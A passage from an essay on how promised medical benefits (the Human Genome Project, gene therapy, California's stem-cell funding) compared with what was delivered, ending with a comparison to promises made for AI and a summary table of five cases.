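On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced at the White House that scientists had completed a first draft of the human genome, the full sequence of human DNA. He said it would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", and that "our children's children" might know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, who led a private rival, stood beside him.

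Most of the public money for the Human Genome Project had already been committed by the time of the announcement. Congress had funded the project since 1990, and the US share came to about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Congress was also halfway through doubling the NIH budget, which it had begun in 1998. The announcement therefore helped justify existing spending and encouraged more. In 2008, Congress also banned genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers.

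Private investors lost a lot of money. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes deCODE, a company that planned to find disease genes in Iceland's population. Many Icelanders gave it their genetic information and also bought its shares, with their government's encouragement. By October 2002 the shares had fallen to less than a tenth of their original value. The company went bankrupt in 2009, but its science was good enough for the drug company Amgen to buy it in 2012 for $415 million.

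In 2001, Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2020 there would be new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness. In 2010, ten years after the White House announcement, Collins wrote in *Nature* that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". The same year, a team led by Nina Paynter tested whether 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease could predict it in 19,000 women. The variants added nothing useful, and family history was a better predictor.

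The benefits since then have been substantial, but they came late and are still far from what Clinton described. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today. Doctors sequence tumours to choose drugs, and they can test a fetus for Down's syndrome from the mother's blood. Drugs that lower cholesterol by blocking the protein PCSK9 arrived in 2015, after geneticists had found families with unusual versions of its gene. Perhaps the best evidence is a 2024 study in *Nature*, in which Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic evidence supported their target. Better odds across many diseases are roughly what one would hope for from better basic knowledge.

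Other successes of the period came from outside the genome project. Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients in 2001, and journalists presented it as the beginning of genomic medicine. But researchers had found the abnormal chromosome behind the disease in 1960 and identified the faulty gene in the 1980s. The most important new diabetes drugs of the 2010s, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone that scientists discovered before the genome project began. The fall in American cancer deaths since 1991 is due more to people giving up smoking than to genomics.

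The forecast remained persuasive even though the cures had not arrived. In 2011 the research organisation Battelle calculated that the project had returned about $140 for every dollar the government invested, a figure that attributed nearly all of the genomics industry's output to the project. A foundation linked to a maker of sequencing equipment paid for the study. President Obama cited the $140 figure in his 2013 State of the Union speech, then immediately spoke of scientists who were mapping the brain to find answers to Alzheimer's disease. He was using a generous estimate of one programme's success to support another.

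Some scholars warned that the hype would destroy trust in genetics, but American polls show little sign of that. In the General Social Survey, which has asked the same question since the 1970s, about 40% of adults said they had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in both 2000 and 2010. The question covers all of science, so it could miss a loss of confidence in genetics.

### Gene therapy

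Gene therapy treats a disease by adding, replacing or repairing genes in a patient's cells. In September 1990, doctors at the NIH gave the first approved gene therapy to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with a severe inherited immune deficiency called ADA-SCID. She did well, and the trial made gene therapy famous. But she was also taking a new drug that supplied the enzyme she lacked, so nobody could tell how much the gene therapy had helped.

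By 1995 the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy, and regulators had approved more than 100 trials. The NIH director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to review the field. The panel found that no trial had definitely shown a benefit to patients. It blamed "overselling" by researchers and their sponsors, whether universities, government or companies, for the widespread belief that the treatment was further advanced than it was. The panel advised researchers to return to basic questions, especially how to make better viruses for carrying genes.

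The warning was official, public and accurate, but researchers largely carried on with their trials. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined one at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial tested safety, so he could not expect to benefit from it. On 13 September 1999 doctors infused a modified cold virus into his liver, and he died four days later of a massive immune reaction.

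Investigators found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's own limit for taking part, and that the researchers had not promptly told the regulator about side effects in earlier patients. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. James Wilson, who led the institute, held a stake in a company that could profit from the work. The NIH then asked other teams about similar viruses and learned that they had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious side effects. The FDA stopped the institute's trials, and the government tightened its monitoring of gene therapy.

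In France, gene therapy gave children with another immune deficiency working immune systems, but by early 2003 two of them had developed leukaemia because the virus used in the treatment had switched on a cancer gene. Months later, Brown reports, the British government still promised £10 million to revive gene therapy research and suggested that licensed treatments might arrive within five to ten years.

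The British forecast was about right. In 2012 the European Union approved Glybera, a treatment for a very rare disorder of fat metabolism. It was so expensive, and the disease so rare, that doctors gave it to only one paying patient before the company withdrew it. A treatment for ADA-SCID, DeSilva's disease, followed in 2016. The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, for leukaemia and an inherited form of blindness. Zolgensma, for babies with a fatal muscle-wasting disease, came in 2019 at $2.1 million a dose. The first CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for sickle cell disease, followed in 2023.

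These benefits came through the programme, though late, and partly by the route that the 1995 panel had recommended. Zolgensma uses a different, safer virus, which Wilson's laboratory discovered after the FDA stopped his institute's trials. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby known as KJ a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. KJ had a liver defect closely related to Gelsinger's, and the team included researchers from the university that ran Gelsinger's trial.

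Gene therapy still has serious safety and commercial problems. In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving an approved gene therapy. Bluebird bio sold itself that year for a tiny fraction of its peak value because few patients had received its three approved treatments for rare diseases.

### California's stem-cell votes

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell, so researchers hoped to grow replacements for cells patients had lost. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for work on them, because making the cells destroys embryos. California's voters responded in November 2004 by passing Proposition 71 with 59% of the vote. It let the state borrow $3 billion over ten years and set up an agency to spend it, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM). Repaying the debt with interest would cost about $6 billion.

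The campaign told voters that the research could lead to treatments for cancer, diabetes, Alzheimer's and many other diseases. It also paid for an economic analysis that forecast $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion in state revenue and health care savings. Alzheimer's was a poor example, since it damages the brain so widely that replacing cells would be very difficult. Ronald McKay, a stem-cell researcher at the NIH, told the Washington Post in 2004 that scientists did not correct the public because "people need a fairy tale."

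In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) at the agency's request. It praised the science but found that too many board members came from institutions that received CIRM grants. California received its first royalty payment, about $190,000, in 2018.

By then the original reason for the agency had gone, because President Obama had lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009. Its supporters still asked for $5.5 billion more, and Proposition 14 passed in November 2020 with 51% of the vote.

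At the time of that second vote, the FDA had not approved any treatment made from embryonic stem cells. CIRM had helped to fund the early development of two approved cancer drugs, but both are ordinary pills. Its most impressive result was a gene therapy for ADA-SCID. In 2021 Donald Kohn of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues reported that the therapy had restored immunity in 48 of 50 children, in work that CIRM had partly funded. The therapy alters blood-forming stem cells from the children's own bodies, a type that doctors had been transplanting for decades and that Bush's policy never restricted. So California's money helped to cure children, but with a different technology from the one voters had mainly heard about.

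The hope for diabetes is closer to being fulfilled, mostly because of work elsewhere. In 2025 the drug company Vertex reported that 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after a full dose of insulin-making cells grown from embryonic stem cells. The method came from Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard. CIRM had spent tens of millions of dollars on a rival approach at a San Diego company, ViaCyte, which Vertex bought in 2022.

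Support fell by eight percentage points between the two votes, though a majority still approved the second request. The drop is weak evidence of lost trust, because the second request was nearly twice as large, it came during a pandemic that had damaged the state's finances, and defying Bush was no longer a reason to vote yes.

### How AI differs

General-purpose AI already earns a great deal of money, whereas gene therapy had almost no sales for its first 25 years. An AI company can therefore survive the failure of its medical promises, because programmers will go on paying for its models. GM crops are the closest precedent. They were profitable before Golden Rice and kept spreading while it stalled, so the companies that had advertised it suffered little. Revenue from other uses makes investors safer, but it also means that nobody may ever have to explain why the promised cures never arrived.

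AI developers also warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, whereas the Penn researchers left the deaths of monkeys out of a consent form and seed companies insisted that their crops were safe. The nearest parallel is nuclear energy. Eisenhower opened "Atoms for Peace" by describing the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb, then offered medicine and electricity as better uses of the same science. His frankness may have made him seem more sincere, but it did not prevent a later loss of trust. Warnings from AI developers may also make them seem more sincere, but people who hear about both cures and extinction can conclude that it is safest to refuse the technology.

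Optimists would stress that AI can do research, which none of the earlier technologies could. AI agents have proved important theorems and can run laboratory software. If AI removes some of the obstacles that delayed gene therapy, such as the need for a safer virus, past delays will be a poor guide to future ones. Delays caused by trials, prices, courts and farmers' preferences are more likely to recur.

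### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Benefit cited | Larger programme | Money or rules that followed | When the benefit came | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioisotopes | Cancer treatment and medical research | Nuclear power | Private reactors from 1954; limited liability from 1957 | Within about five years, mostly without power stations | Fear of fallout spread to isotopes and even to MRI |
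| Golden Rice | Preventing blindness and death in children | Commercial GM crops | No clear effect; GM crops spread anyway | Planting began about 20 years later and stopped in 2024; conventional nutrition programmes helped sooner | Many more people think GM food unsafe than safe |
| Human Genome Project | An end to most diseases | Genomic research and industry | About $2.7 billion, mostly before the announcement; a 2008 law against discrimination | Late and partial, from about 2010 | No visible fall in confidence in science |
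| Gene therapy | Cures for inherited diseases, then for many others | NIH research and private companies | About $200 million a year by 1995; stricter monitoring after 1999 | Late; first European approval in 2012 and first US approvals in 2017 | Damaged by Gelsinger's death; funding later recovered |
| California's stem cells | Treatments for diabetes, Alzheimer's and others | A new state research agency | $3 billion in 2004 and $5.5 billion in 2020 | None from embryonic cells by 2020; some cures by other methods | A second vote passed narrowly |

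The wait was shortest for isotopes, whose promised medical benefits were also the most modest. Doctors already knew that radiation could shrink tumours and mainly lacked a cheap supply of it, whereas gene therapists and stem-cell researchers still had to find out whether their methods worked.

The five cases are not a representative sample, so their average is a poor guide to AI's future. People remember Golden Rice for the fight over it and Gelsinger for his death, and historians write about programmes that left large archives. Promises that come true quickly soon look like ordinary progress. Americans began donating dimes for a polio vaccine in 1938 and got one in 1955. In 2020 the US government committed more than $10 billion to COVID vaccines, and the first two were ready within a year. Promises that never attracted money are also missing, since they left few records. All five cases are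 largely American, and four concern biology.

A fairer test would start with promises made in the same period, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did something like this in 2003. They collected 101 papers, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly claimed a discovery would lead to a new treatment or means of prevention. About 20 years later, 27 of the discoveries had reached a randomised trial, five had led to a licensed use, and one of those was in wide use. The study followed single discoveries, and a large programme makes thousands. Even this success rate could therefore justify a good deal of spending, though it gives much less reason to believe in any particular cure.
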